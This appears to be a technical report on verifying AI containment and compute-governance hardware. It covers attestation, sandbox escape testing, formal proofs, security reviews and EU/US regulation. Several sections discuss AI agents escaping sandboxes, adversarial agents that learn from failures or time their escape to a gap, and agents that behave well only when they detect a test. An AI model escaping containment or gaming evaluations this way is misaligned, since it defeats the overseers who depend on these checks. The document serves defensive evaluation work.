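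The number of chips an owner has to compromise also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that breaking rules on training would require many compromised chips, while a few could be enough to break rules on fine-tuning or use of a finished model. Suppose inspectors examine 300 randomly chosen chips out of 10,000 and always recognise tampering. They have about a 95% chance of finding at least one compromised chip if the owner has compromised 100, but only about a 26% chance if the owner has compromised 10. Physical inspection could therefore partly make up for weak chip security when checking large training runs, but would help much less with violations that need only a few chips.

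An owner can also avoid attestation without breaking it. NVIDIA's threat model doesn't cover an operator who switches off the server or blocks its network. This does little harm to a company protecting its model, because the model stops running. But a regulator who receives no attestation can't tell whether the machine is off or doing forbidden work. The rules would have to treat a missing attestation as a possible violation, and the regulator would also need to know about chips that never send one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards to catch secret production and stockpiles.

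Better physical protection would help, and the sealed enclosure in flexible hardware-enabled guarantees is meant to provide it. But the paper describing this design warns that existing tamper protection may not be good enough for high-stakes international use, and that physical defences are harder to verify mathematically than software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests regular audits against new AI hardware standards modelled on FIPS. Such a standard could require AI servers to resist tampering by their owners, as the upper levels of FIPS 140 already require of cryptographic modules.

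### What changed in 2026

Confidential computing now covers more of the hardware. On NVIDIA's Hopper generation, traffic between GPUs was unencrypted even when eight of them worked in one confidential virtual machine. Blackwell encrypts these links, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a chain of attestation that covers such a system. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs.

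This makes *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an April study of how hardware could support regulation and treaties, partly out of date. The study based its assessment mainly on the Hopper H100 and found the technology better suited to checking a single GPU than a whole training run. Covering a rack is a large improvement, but the biggest training runs use many thousands of GPUs. The study's broader conclusion, that attestation on AI chips needs more research before governments can depend on it, still seems right given the 2025 findings.

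NVIDIA has also described the scope of its protections more clearly since its 2023 post. Its documentation hub now lists three types of deployment with different trust boundaries. For AI laboratories that use dedicated servers, the infrastructure's owner is outside the trust boundary, but the laboratory's own host software and administrators are inside it. This helps a laboratory protect its models from a cloud provider, but does little to help a regulator constrain the laboratory.

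Even with these changes, Intel and AMD treat physical attacks on the host's memory as out of scope. Encrypting the links between GPUs doesn't protect a key in the processor, and a larger protected area may hold more valuable models. Root keys can also leak. In March 2026 a researcher extracted one from Intel's Gemini Lake, an older family of low-cost processors, and Unmitigated Risk describes the flaw as unpatchable because the key is fixed in the hardware. The extraction doesn't show that current server chips have the same flaw.

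Certificates could settle some of these questions, but NVIDIA's white paper does not cover certification. A buyer should check whether any security targets for the processor and GPU include an attacker who owns the server. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a review of AI on devices outside data centres, recommends that any claim of physical resistance list which attacks the vendor tested, which it mitigated and which it excluded. For an AI server, this list should cover the processor, its memory and the GPU together, because the 2025 attacks reached the GPU's attestation through the processor.

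## What tests, proofs and open inspection can show

A vendor's threat model lists attackers but doesn't show that the product resists them. To find out, somebody can attack the product and count the failures, prove mathematically that its code follows its specification, or let outsiders read the design and look for mistakes. Each method leaves gaps, which a buyer can often identify from the published details.

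### CrowdStrike's clean record

The security company CrowdStrike runs AI agents that look for software flaws and try to exploit them, so it has a strong reason to contain them. Its post *Secure Agent Harness Execution* reports that none of these agents has so far escaped its intended sandbox. Aviatrix, another security company, dates the post to 4 August 2026.

CrowdStrike's containment consists of software, virtual machines and network rules, with no dedicated card. But a hardware vendor could make the same claim, and a buyer would need the same details to judge it.

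| What a reader needs to know | What CrowdStrike discloses |
|---|---|
| How many trials there were | "Extensive" testing, but no number |
| Which AI models took part | "Diverse models", but no names or versions |
| How hard the agents tried to get out | Nothing on time or number of attempts |
| Who did the testing | CrowdStrike itself |
| Which protections were switched on | Seven layers, some of which may be inactive in a given experiment |
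| What counted as an escape | Seven kinds of unauthorised behaviour, from stealing data to overspending |
| How it would have noticed an escape | Logs of blocked and sensitive actions, but no account of a search for escapes that the logs missed |

The definition of an escape is commendably broad, since a narrow one would make a clean record easy to achieve. However, it exempts anything a task permits, and some of CrowdStrike's tasks permit agents to break out of systems or remove data. It's also unclear whether the company applied the whole definition to its record. Running up a huge bill inside the sandbox would count as an escape under the definition, but would not cross a "sandbox boundary".

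CrowdStrike's main argument for its design is that the layers fail independently. Four of them form nested barriers: a restricted network, a disposable virtual machine, containers (which separate programs that share an operating system), and a program called ward that limits each agent to named files and network addresses. If each barrier failed independently 10% of the time, all four would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But on Linux, ward and the containers probably depend on the same kernel, the core of the operating system. If one kernel flaw defeated both, the figure would rise to one in 1,000.

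In its closing checklist, CrowdStrike marks the system as "independently testable" because it has an automated regression suite, a set of tests that engineers rerun after each change. The suite is useful, but running it isn't the same as having an outsider test the system. The post's list of limitations is more informative than the clean record. For example, CrowdStrike acknowledges that its command filter recognises only known patterns, and that an agent acting through an unanticipated channel would bypass two of the seven layers.

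### What a run of failed escapes can rule out

Suppose CrowdStrike or a hardware vendor did publish the number of trials, n. If the trials are independent and an agent has a chance p of escaping in each one, the chance of seeing no escapes is (1 − p)^n.

A clean run is reasonable evidence against any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that passes this test satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p for small p.

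Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster themselves. The approximation works when there are more than about 30 cases.

| Trials with no escape | Highest escape rate not ruled out | Escapes at 1,000 sessions a day |
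|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 a day |
| 300 | 0.99% | About 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |
| 1.1 million | 0.0003% | 1 a year |

After 300 trials without an escape, the true escape rate could still be anywhere from zero to just under 1%. At the upper end, a company running 1,000 sessions a day might have about ten escapes daily. A large AI company could afford to run many more trials. At ten minutes each, 1.1 million trials would keep 1,000 machines busy for about eight days.

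Making the trials independent is much harder. If a vendor runs one model 30 times on each of ten tasks, the agent may do nearly the same thing every time, so the 300 trials could provide little more evidence than ten, for which the bound is 26%. Trials in which the agent never tried to leave don't count. If the agent tried in only 30 of the 300 trials, the bound is 9.5%.

Buyers also have to allow for the results that vendors don't publish. If 20 vendors each ran 300 trials on a product that let 1% of attempts through, about one of them would see no failures by luck. That vendor could advertise its result while the others left theirs unpublished.

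A test record with a failure can be better evidence than a clean one if it covers many more trials. One escape in 3,000 trials gives an upper bound of about 0.16% on the escape rate, compared with 0.99% for no escapes in 300. If the vendor then fixes the flaw, the product has changed, so strictly speaking the trial count restarts at zero.

### Adversaries that learn or wait

The bound is useful for accidents, such as an agent that crosses a limit by mistake while doing ordinary work. It assumes that the chance of escape stays the same from one trial to the next, which isn't true of an adversary that learns from its failures. After 5,000 failed attempts, such an adversary may find a method that works and succeed nearly every time from then on, which no average over those 5,000 attempts would have predicted.

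An adversary can also choose when to act. Suppose a containment card lets traffic through for one minute a week while it restarts. A short trial at a random time has about a one in 10,000 chance of falling in that minute, so 300 trials would have only about a 3% chance of catching the gap. An agent that can tell when the card is restarting could use the gap every week. Similarly, an agent that can distinguish a test from real work could behave well in every test.

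Tests of this kind also rarely reach states that are hard to trigger from outside, such as a crash in the program that checks requests.

A better test lets the attackers adapt. The vendor gives skilled people the source code, the hardware and the results of each failed attempt, then reports how long they worked. A result such as "Two experts with the source code found no way out in 30 days" describes the effort an attack takes without assuming a fixed escape rate. It sets a lower limit only for those two experts, and another expert might find a way out on the first day.

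Public challenges are an inexpensive way to test a system against real people who can change tactics. In 2021 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON to take over a drone that ran on seL4, an operating system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) reports that nobody succeeded, but not how many people tried or for how long. Anyone who knew of a flaw might also have kept it secret for a more valuable use.

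### What the seL4 proofs establish

A proof can cover every case, including ones that no tester would think of. The best example for containment is seL4, because it is designed to keep programs on the same machine apart. It is a microkernel, so it does only the work that needs full control of the hardware and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. As a result, it has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in a mainstream operating system.

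The seL4 project has several connected proofs, all of which a computer has checked:

- **Functional correctness:** the kernel's source code does what its specification describes and nothing else.
- **Binary correctness:** the machine code that the processor runs does the same as the source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translated it.
- **Security:** a program cannot change another's data, take its resources or learn its secrets without authorisation.
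- **Initialisation:** the system starts up with the access rights that its designers specified.

This rules out whole classes of common error, including buffer overflows, the most common flaw in Janovsky and colleagues' study of certified products. A containment vendor could use such a kernel to put the program that filters an agent's traffic and the untrusted network software in separate compartments.

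The project's own record suggests that the proofs work. It has found no functional defects in the verified code since it completed the first proof in 2009, despite more than 15 years of tests and use. Over the same period, it has found defects in configurations without a proof and in every kind of code that the proofs leave out. The comparison is good because many of the same engineers presumably wrote both kinds of code. Although the project reports on itself, its code and proofs are public, so an outsider who found a defect could contradict its record.

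*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, which the seL4 project quotes, reports outsiders' tests of another program with a correctness proof, the compiler CompCert. The researchers spent about six years of processor time looking for errors in it. In its central part, they found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler they tested.

The first seL4 proof covered 8,500 lines of code and took 11 person-years. AI systems that can write machine-checked proofs have probably reduced the effort since then, but it still depends on size. Heiser writes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a component ten times as large would take about a hundred times the work. Splitting it into ten modules could in theory cut that to ten times the work, though he calls this highly optimistic. This favours proving a small core of fixed blocking rules over proving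 everything on a containment card. Nobody has a full specification to prove the AI classifiers against.

### Where the seL4 proofs stop

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the proofs hold. Several of them would matter a great deal in an AI server:

| Assumption | Why it matters for containment |
|---|---|
| The hardware works correctly and nobody has tampered with it | The machine's owner may be the adversary |
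| About 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors are correct | Engineers have reviewed this code by hand but not proved it |
| The kernel has started up correctly | Some 1,200 lines of start-up code are outside the proof |
| Other devices don't overwrite the kernel's memory | Network cards and AI chips can access memory directly |
| Secrets leak only through channels in the model | Timing is not in the model |

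The assumption about devices is the most problematic. GPUs and data processing units such as BlueField have direct access to the host's memory. Servers usually restrict this access with an IOMMU, a component that controls which parts of memory each device can reach. Heiser relies on the IOMMU to keep a faulty device driver from compromising the rest of a system. But according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of the proved configurations takes the IOMMU into account, so this protection depends on code and hardware that nobody has proved correct.

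The proofs also apply only to particular hardware and settings. The list of verified configurations includes the full set of properties for one board, the Sabre Lite, which has an older 32-bit Arm processor. For 64-bit Intel-type processors, it includes functional correctness but no security proofs. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that the proofs still covered only one processor core at a time, while server processors have dozens. He expected the security proofs for 64-bit Arm to be finished by mid-2026 and those for the version that guarantees response times in 2027.

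A vendor can truthfully advertise a "formally verified kernel" while shipping a version that no proof covers. A buyer should ask which configuration was verified and check that the product uses it unchanged.

Someone outside the vendor must also be able to check the proof. Petrie and Aarne report that NVIDIA's GPUs contain small processors whose security logic appears to have a formal proof. That would be a good sign about NVIDIA's engineering, but a buyer who can't see the specification or rerun the proof has to rely on NVIDIA's account of what it covers. By contrast, anyone can download and run the proofs for seL4.

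### Why the highest certificates don't require proved code

A product at EAL 7, "formally verified design and tested", need not come with a proof of its code. At EAL 6, the vendor must supply a formal model of selected security policies. At EAL 7, it must also formally specify the product's functions and high-level design, and show that these descriptions agree with each other. For the last step, from the design to the code, the seL4 project notes that an informal mapping is enough. The project has an interest in pointing this out, but *Mind the Gap*, by Beckert, Bruns and Grebing, reached the same conclusion about an earlier version of the standard.

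Beckert and colleagues explain that a Common Criteria evaluation works from a hierarchy of documents, the lowest of which is a representation of the implementation. Supporters of the standard regard proof of the code as separate, complementary evidence. There was also a practical reason to keep it separate, since vendors already found the required proofs between documents very laborious. By March 2010, only three hardware devices and no software products had reached EAL 6 or higher. Common Criteria still describes EAL 7 as practical only for products with "tightly focused security functionality".

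The formal proofs behind a product's certification may not cover its source code. The Mondex electronic purse, a smartcard that held money, passed at the top level of ITSEC, the European standard that preceded Common Criteria. It had a formal specification and proofs done by hand, but neither covered the source code. Researchers later wrote a new version of the Mondex protocol and proved its code correct, but the certified cards used different code.

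A formal policy model stating that private keys never leave the chip would not have caught ROCA. The statement would have been true of every affected chip, because attackers calculated the private key from the public one. To catch the flaw, somebody would have had to specify how unpredictable the primes must be and then prove that the library met this requirement. EUCLEAK would have been even harder to catch, since a model of the chip's logic doesn't include electromagnetic emissions.

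Beckert and colleagues argue that certification should accept proofs of the code within the existing levels, perhaps in place of some functional tests, rather than add an EAL 8. A vendor of a containment product could voluntarily produce such proofs for the component that blocks traffic and publish the result alongside the certificate.

### Published security reviews

Proofs are rare, so most buyers will depend on experts who have read the code. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares designs for data centre equipment, started a programme for such reviews in 2023 called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). It covers firmware, the low-level software built into devices, which a containment card needs to work.

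*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes a review that starts with a threat model and then proceeds at one of three depths. Scope 1 looks for vulnerabilities in individual components. Scope 2 also covers how components interact, and Scope 3 adds resistance to physical attack, often with hands-on testing. The vendor receives a detailed report, fixes what it can and has the fixes checked. A short public report follows only if the vendor asks for one.

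An endorsement confirms that a device was reviewed by a standard method. The review does not pass or fail the device, but the short report lists any issues that remain. Microsoft, however, describes the result as a signed statement attesting "to the quality of the component". A buyer should check the open issues and the scope before accepting that description, because a device with a Scope 1 review may have had no physical testing.

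S.A.F.E. has some of the same conflicts of interest as Common Criteria. According to the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, the vendor chooses its reviewer from an approved list. NCC Group helped design the programme and is also an approved reviewer. Because the vendor controls publication, a bad review may never appear. But S.A.F.E. handles updates much better than a traditional certificate, because each endorsement applies to one firmware version, and for the next version the reviewer can concentrate on what has changed.

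In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements for reviewers to check devices against. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which also promotes a review service from the testing company Keysight, gives examples. Firmware must resist attempts to reinstall an older, flawed version, and servers need a dedicated root of trust, a protected component that checks everything else as the machine starts.

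S.O.L.I.D.'s device categories could be a problem for containment. The article lists extra requirements on memory and the root of trust for servers, AI accelerators, and network equipment such as routers, but only the general baseline and networking requirements for network cards. A containment card has its own processor and memory and makes security decisions for the whole machine, so a buyer should ask for a review against the stricter list.

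### What 30 days of inspection found in Caliptra

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their own processors. Microsoft commissioned NCC Group to review it under S.A.F.E., and Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues published the full report, *Caliptra Security Assessment*, in 2023. A buyer can learn much more from the report than from a certificate, because the reviewers state how much work they did and what they left out.

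Two consultants spent 30 person-days reviewing three layers of Caliptra's firmware. They found several significant flaws, including a high-risk one in the permanent code that checks other firmware before it runs. Finding that flaw was valuable because nobody can patch permanent code once the chip is made. The developers fixed every reported flaw by 13 October 2023, and NCC Group checked the fixes.

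The circuit design was outside the review's scope, although the consultants looked briefly at the part that handles elliptic-curve cryptography. The firmware contained hundreds of code blocks that switch off some of the programming language's safety checks. The consultants didn't have time to examine them all, so they concentrated on those an attacker could reach from outside. They also had to work from an outdated version of one specification, because the current draft was open only to members of the industry group that wrote it.

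While checking the fixes, NCC Group discovered another flaw, so it had clearly not found them all in thirty days. A single review gives no estimate of how many flaws remain, but two independent reviews would. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, then the second team found half of what the first team found. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total, and the two teams together have found 25 of them. This estimate tends to be too low, because both teams are likely to find the easy flaws. Even so, a buyer of containment hardware could learn more from two modest reviews than from one long one.

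### Open designs and bug bounties

Caliptra and OpenTitan, an open design for a complete security chip, let anyone look for mistakes without signing a confidentiality agreement. Infineon's customers could not do this with the library behind ROCA. Petrie and Aarne argue that a small, dedicated processor suits this approach much better than a whole AI chip does. It is simpler, it doesn't have to be as fast, and its maker could publish the design without giving away trade secrets.

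But the published design may not match the chip in the server. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the design. If every sampled chip matches, the sample size gives an upper bound on the share of altered chips. This kind of bound works better here than for agents, because a finished chip can't learn from the inspection. A sample would expose a factory that altered every chip, but probably not one that altered five chips for a particular customer.

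Petrie and Aarne also suggest running the same checks on processors from three manufacturers and accepting the majority result. A back door in one manufacturer's processors then couldn't change the result unless the others had the same weakness.

An open component also depends on the closed parts around it. When NCC Group reviewed Caliptra, another part of the chip had to load Caliptra's firmware. Caliptra checked the firmware's signature, but Kisliakov and colleagues still warned that this arrangement gave buyers more components to trust. They recommended letting Caliptra load its own firmware. A vendor that advertises an open root of trust should explain how the root of trust connects to the rest of the product.

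Vendors can encourage outsiders to look for flaws by offering a bug bounty, a payment for each flaw reported. An unclaimed bounty is better evidence of security when the prize is larger. Suppose that searching for a way past a containment card takes an expert six months, costs $150,000 and succeeds one time in five. The expert would need a prize of at least $750,000 to break even on average, so an unclaimed prize of $50,000 is little evidence that no such flaw exists. Buyers should also ask which parts of the product the bounty covers and whether participants get the hardware, since few independent researchers own an AI server.

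### Harm through permitted connections

Tests, proofs and reviews of a barrier deal with traffic that the barrier should stop. They don't cover harm that an agent does through connections it is allowed to use.

An agent with permission to use the web can fill in a form on a government site without breaching any barrier. A containment card that allows web traffic might pass the request as its rules require, and a test that counted only breaches would record no failure.

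CrowdStrike blocks every destination that a task doesn't need and replaces real systems with simulated ones, which goes further than most web access rules. But some connection usually has to stay open, if only to the AI model that runs the agent. CrowdStrike says removing data is "impossible at the network layer", but this can be true only of destinations that aren't on the permitted list. A buyer should ask for tests of both the barrier and what an agent can do through each permitted connection.

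### How long a result stays valid

A test result becomes less useful as people find new flaws in the product, and AI agents like CrowdStrike's may speed up the search. This applies to containment hardware too. Dell's *DSA-2026-119* (2026), a notice to owners of its servers, gives a high impact rating to a group of vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's BlueField and ConnectX network cards and their DOCA software. The notice doesn't show that an agent could have got past Sentry, but buyers should no longer be running the older firmware, so a clean test on it is out of date.

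If AI doubled the speed at which people find flaws, a test result that used to be reliable for a year would be reliable for about six months. The contained agents are also improving, so 300 failed escape attempts by last year's model are weak evidence about this year's. A vendor should give the date, firmware version and AI model for each result, and repeat the tests when the firmware or model changes substantially or much time has passed.

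A correct proof about a piece of code remains correct as long as the code stays the same, however capable the attacker becomes. Its assumptions can still fail, for example when somebody discovers a new way to make a processor misbehave. A buyer who relies on a proof therefore has to watch a short list of assumptions rather than keep paying for new tests.

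## What law and procurement rules let buyers and regulators demand

If a vendor refuses to hand over its test records or the laboratory's report, most private buyers can only buy from another vendor. Regulators and some government buyers have more power. In the EU, a certification scheme places duties on vendors for as long as they hold a certificate, and the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law, sets security requirements for almost all products with digital parts. In the United States, the main tools are government purchasing rules and the law against deceptive advertising.

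### Duties that come with an EU certificate

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) created the EU's Common Criteria scheme (EUCC), which has applied since 27 February 2025. A laboratory and a certification body always examine the product, because vendors can't assess themselves under the scheme. Applying is generally voluntary, but a vendor that applies makes binding commitments to advertise the product as certified only within the certificate's scope and to sell under the certificate only units that are "strictly identical" to the certified one. A vendor whose certificate covers only a containment card's start-up code could not present the card's AI monitoring as certified.

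The vendor, laboratory and certification body must keep the evaluation documents for five years after the certificate expires. The vendor must also keep a specimen of the product. This would help in a case like Cisco's, where the company could no longer find the source code it needed to investigate a suspected flaw.

Once the product is on sale, the vendor must watch for vulnerabilities in it and in its known dependencies. The certification body monitors the vendor, and a national authority supervises both. Each year the authority must sample at least 4% of certificates, based on a risk assessment. If it chose 4% at random each year, a certificate would have about an 18% chance of being sampled during a five-year life (1 − 0.96^5 ≈ 0.18).

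This check is only partly independent. If the authority wants a sampled product reviewed, the body that issued the certificate reviews it, with help from the laboratory that passed the product. In Germany, the authority and the certifier also belong to the same agency. A certificate that BSI (2026) issued in April for an Infineon smartcard chip names a separate division of BSI as the supervising authority.

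### When a certificate is withdrawn

EUCC sets out what happens when somebody finds a possible vulnerability in a certified product:

1. The vendor records it and analyses its effect on the target of evaluation, scoring the attack potential where applicable.
2. If the vulnerability probably affects the product's conformity with its certificate, the vendor reports this to the certification body or the national authority.
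3. If an attacker of the strength covered by the certificate could exploit the vulnerability, and the vendor can fix it, the vendor proposes a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate.
4. If such an attacker could exploit it and the vendor can't fix it, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

A flaw in a chip's permanent code could therefore end its certificate. But the vendor judges the flaw first and considers only the target of evaluation, so a host flaw that lets an agent bypass the card may not affect the certificate.

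The scheme also requires vendors of certified components to warn the holders of certificates that depend on those components. In the ROCA case, this rule would have required Infineon to warn card makers whose certificates depended on its components, but not Estonia, a customer that held no certificate.

A certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days while the vendor works on a problem, and the national authority can extend this to a year in total. The vendor must tell its customers about the suspension and the reasons for it, apart from sensitive details. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the status of every certificate. Neither suspension nor withdrawal takes the product off the market, so a buyer who wants a refund needs a contract that provides for one.

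The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), now requires ENISA to publish the security target for each certificate, in English as well as the original language. It also separates minor changes to a product from major ones, which require re-evaluation, and lists repairing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. A customer may therefore have to install a fix before the certificate covers it.

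The amendment also covers products that stay the same while attacks improve. If such a product fails a reassessment, the certification body withdraws the certificate but may issue a new one with a different scope. ENISA now has to publish the security targets, so buyers can more easily spot the narrowing of scope that Janovsky and colleagues found.

EUCC normally offers its top two grades of vulnerability analysis only for smartcards and similar chips, hardware in tamper-protected boxes, and products that match certain listed protection profiles. Any other product needs special approval from the national authority. A network card such as BlueField would probably need this approval, while the proposed guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure might qualify as hardware in a tamper-protected box.

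### Who assesses a product under the Cyber Resilience Act

EUCC is voluntary, but the Cyber Resilience Act will apply to nearly anyone who sells digital products in the EU. Its security requirements become a condition of sale in December 2027 (Stanislavova, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The Act lets most vendors assess their own products but sets stricter rules for products it classes as "important" or "critical" (official text, EUR-Lex).

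Product descriptions in three European Commission documents determine the class. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) puts network cards and processors with protected execution areas in class I of important products. *Annex I Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025) puts firewalls, intrusion prevention systems and hypervisors in class II. *Annex II Critical Products with Digital Elements* (2025) lists TPMs and boxes that protect keys against tampering as critical products. The table applies these descriptions to the parts of a containment system.

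| Product | Probable class | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Complete AI server | None | The vendor |
| Network card, or processor with confidential computing | Important, class I | The vendor if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise an outside body |
| Firewall, intrusion prevention system, hypervisor or container software | Important, class II | An outside body |
| TPM, or sealed box that protects keys | Critical | An outside body; the Commission can require an EU certificate |

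The outside body is usually a notified body, which a government has authorised to carry out these assessments. The vendor can ask it to examine the type of product or to approve the company's quality system. Approving a quality system can improve every product the company makes, but it involves less scrutiny of each one.

A product's class depends on its core function, and extra functions don't change it. For example, a router with a built-in firewall is still a router. A vendor could argue that a BlueField card running Sentry is a network card with extra security functions, which would put it in class I. But Sentry also monitors traffic and stops agents that misbehave, so a regulator could argue that it is an intrusion prevention system in class II. If the vendor prevailed, it might be able to assess the product itself.

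The rule on core functions could also keep a complete server out of the stricter classes, even if it contained a class II component. The Commission's example is a smartphone, which doesn't count as a password manager just because it includes one. The server's vendor would still have to make sure the whole product is secure, but no outside body would have to check.

Another exception lets makers of open-source software assess important products themselves if they publish the technical documentation. If NVIDIA's OpenShell qualified, a buyer would lose the outside assessment but could read documents that vendors usually keep private.

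The vendor of a finished tamper-protected box is responsible for it. According to *CRA standards unlocked cybersecurity requirements for hardware devices with security boxes* (Loiseaux, 2026), a cryptographic chip or an empty enclosure doesn't count as such a box by itself. So a company that assembled a guarantee processor from other suppliers' parts would have to get the complete device assessed.

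Class I vendors can't yet be sure they will be able to assess themselves, because many of the standards are unfinished. The standards body ETSI began the approval process for 17 of them in August 2026, according to Poireault's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026). The first European standard supporting the Act came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Meeting a standard gives a product the legal presumption of conformity only after the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to that standard. If no recognised standard or suitable certification scheme covers a requirement, a class I vendor must have an outside body assess its product against that requirement.

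### Reporting duties since September 2026

One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event: vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines, which run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event:

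| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available |
| Final report on an incident | One month after the fuller notification |

The reports go through an ENISA platform that went live in September (Markovic, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). National response teams and ENISA receive them. The teams pass relevant information to the authorities that police the market. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and tell them how to reduce the harm. If the manufacturer is slow to do so, a national team can inform users itself.

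These duties give buyers earlier warning of real attacks, but a vendor has to report a vulnerability only if it knows that somebody is exploiting it. Reporting other vulnerabilities is voluntary, including those that researchers have demonstrated only in a laboratory, such as EUCLEAK.

It is also unclear how the duties apply to an AI agent that escapes by itself. ENISA defines active exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor", and there may be no such actor when an agent gets around a limit to finish an ordinary task. The escape could still count as a severe incident, because that category includes events that damage a product's ability to protect sensitive data or functions. A buyer could avoid the uncertainty with a contract that requires the vendor to report every known escape within a fixed time.

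### What EU authorities and public buyers can demand

From December 2027, the Act will let national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, demand the data they need to assess a product's design, development and handling of vulnerabilities. This includes internal documents that buyers rarely see. For a containment card, the data should include the vendor's test records and risk assessment. That assessment has to consider the product's intended purpose and foreseeable use, so a vendor that sells a card for containing hostile agents would find it hard to justify leaving those agents out of it.

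If an authority finds that a product breaks the rules, it can order the vendor to fix, withdraw or recall it. It can also act against a product that complies with the Act but poses both a significant cybersecurity risk and a risk to health, fundamental rights, essential services or another public interest. Authorities will carry out coordinated checks of particular types of product and may buy samples for these checks under a false identity.

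These powers are much stronger than the power to withdraw a certificate, but the authority usually needs a reason to investigate. It will also need staff who understand AI agents and hardware attacks.

The Act also requires EU governments to consider whether the digital products they buy meet its requirements. Governments may set additional requirements for specific purposes, including national security, if those requirements are necessary and proportionate. A ministry could therefore ask for an EUCC certificate based on an evaluation that treats the host as hostile, even though the Act doesn't require one.

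Vendors must normally support a product for at least five years, or for its expected life if that is shorter, and state the end date when they sell it. A buyer therefore at least knows how long the vendor must handle vulnerabilities in a containment card.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems, so it applies to containment hardware mostly indirectly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack. A system counts as high-risk mainly because of its use, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure. Running a hiring agent inside a containment product does not make the product high-risk too, but the product may be part of the evidence that the agent is secure.

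The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Buyers should confirm which date applies to their use before relying on Article 15.

The AI Act lets vendors check their own compliance for many high-risk uses. The Cyber Resilience Act limits this where the two laws overlap. For example, if a high-risk AI system is also a class II product, its cybersecurity still needs an outside assessment. A high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its declaration of conformity shows the necessary level of protection.

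Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Commission enforces this duty, which applies to the developer, not to the maker of the containment hardware, and doesn't require any particular kind of hardware.

### US government purchasing

In the United States, the strictest requirements apply to national security systems, such as those of the military and intelligence agencies. Patel explains that to sell products for these systems, vendors need certification against protection profiles from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the American Common Criteria scheme. An accredited laboratory tests the product and NIAP reviews the work, so the vendor can't just declare that it complies.

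NIAP also requires a NIST validation certificate for every cryptographic algorithm the vendor claims, if NIST has a validation programme for it. Patel reports that vendors often have a certificate that doesn't quite match the product. It may leave out the key length in use, come from tests on a different processor, or predate a patch. The laboratory's own tests can't replace a missing certificate. The profiles also require an assessment of where the product's random numbers come from, which can be difficult when the source is inside another company's chip.

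Civilian federal agencies must use validated modules when they rely on cryptography to protect sensitive information, though cloud services can sometimes use a patched version before it is validated. For containment hardware, this requirement helps protect the keys and encrypted connections, but validation doesn't test whether an agent can get out through an unencrypted or permitted route.

NIAP's system works best for familiar functions. An agency could buy a containment card for a national security system if the card were certified as a firewall, even if nobody had checked whether it detects misbehaving agents.

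### False claims and the Evolv case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against companies that make false or unsupported claims. It doesn't need a technical standard for the product to do this, so it can act on claims about new kinds of AI products before any protection profile exists.

In November 2024 the FTC took action against Evolv Technologies, which sold AI-based weapons scanners to schools and other venues. Evolv had advertised that its scanners detected all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items, and that AI made them more accurate and efficient than metal detectors. The FTC alleged that these claims were false or lacked support. According to its complaint, the scanners had missed weapons in schools and flagged harmless belongings. In one case a student brought a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student.

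Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. The settlement barred the company from misrepresenting how well its scanners worked and let some school customers cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. By the time of the settlement, some of those schools had relied on the scanners for about two and a half years.

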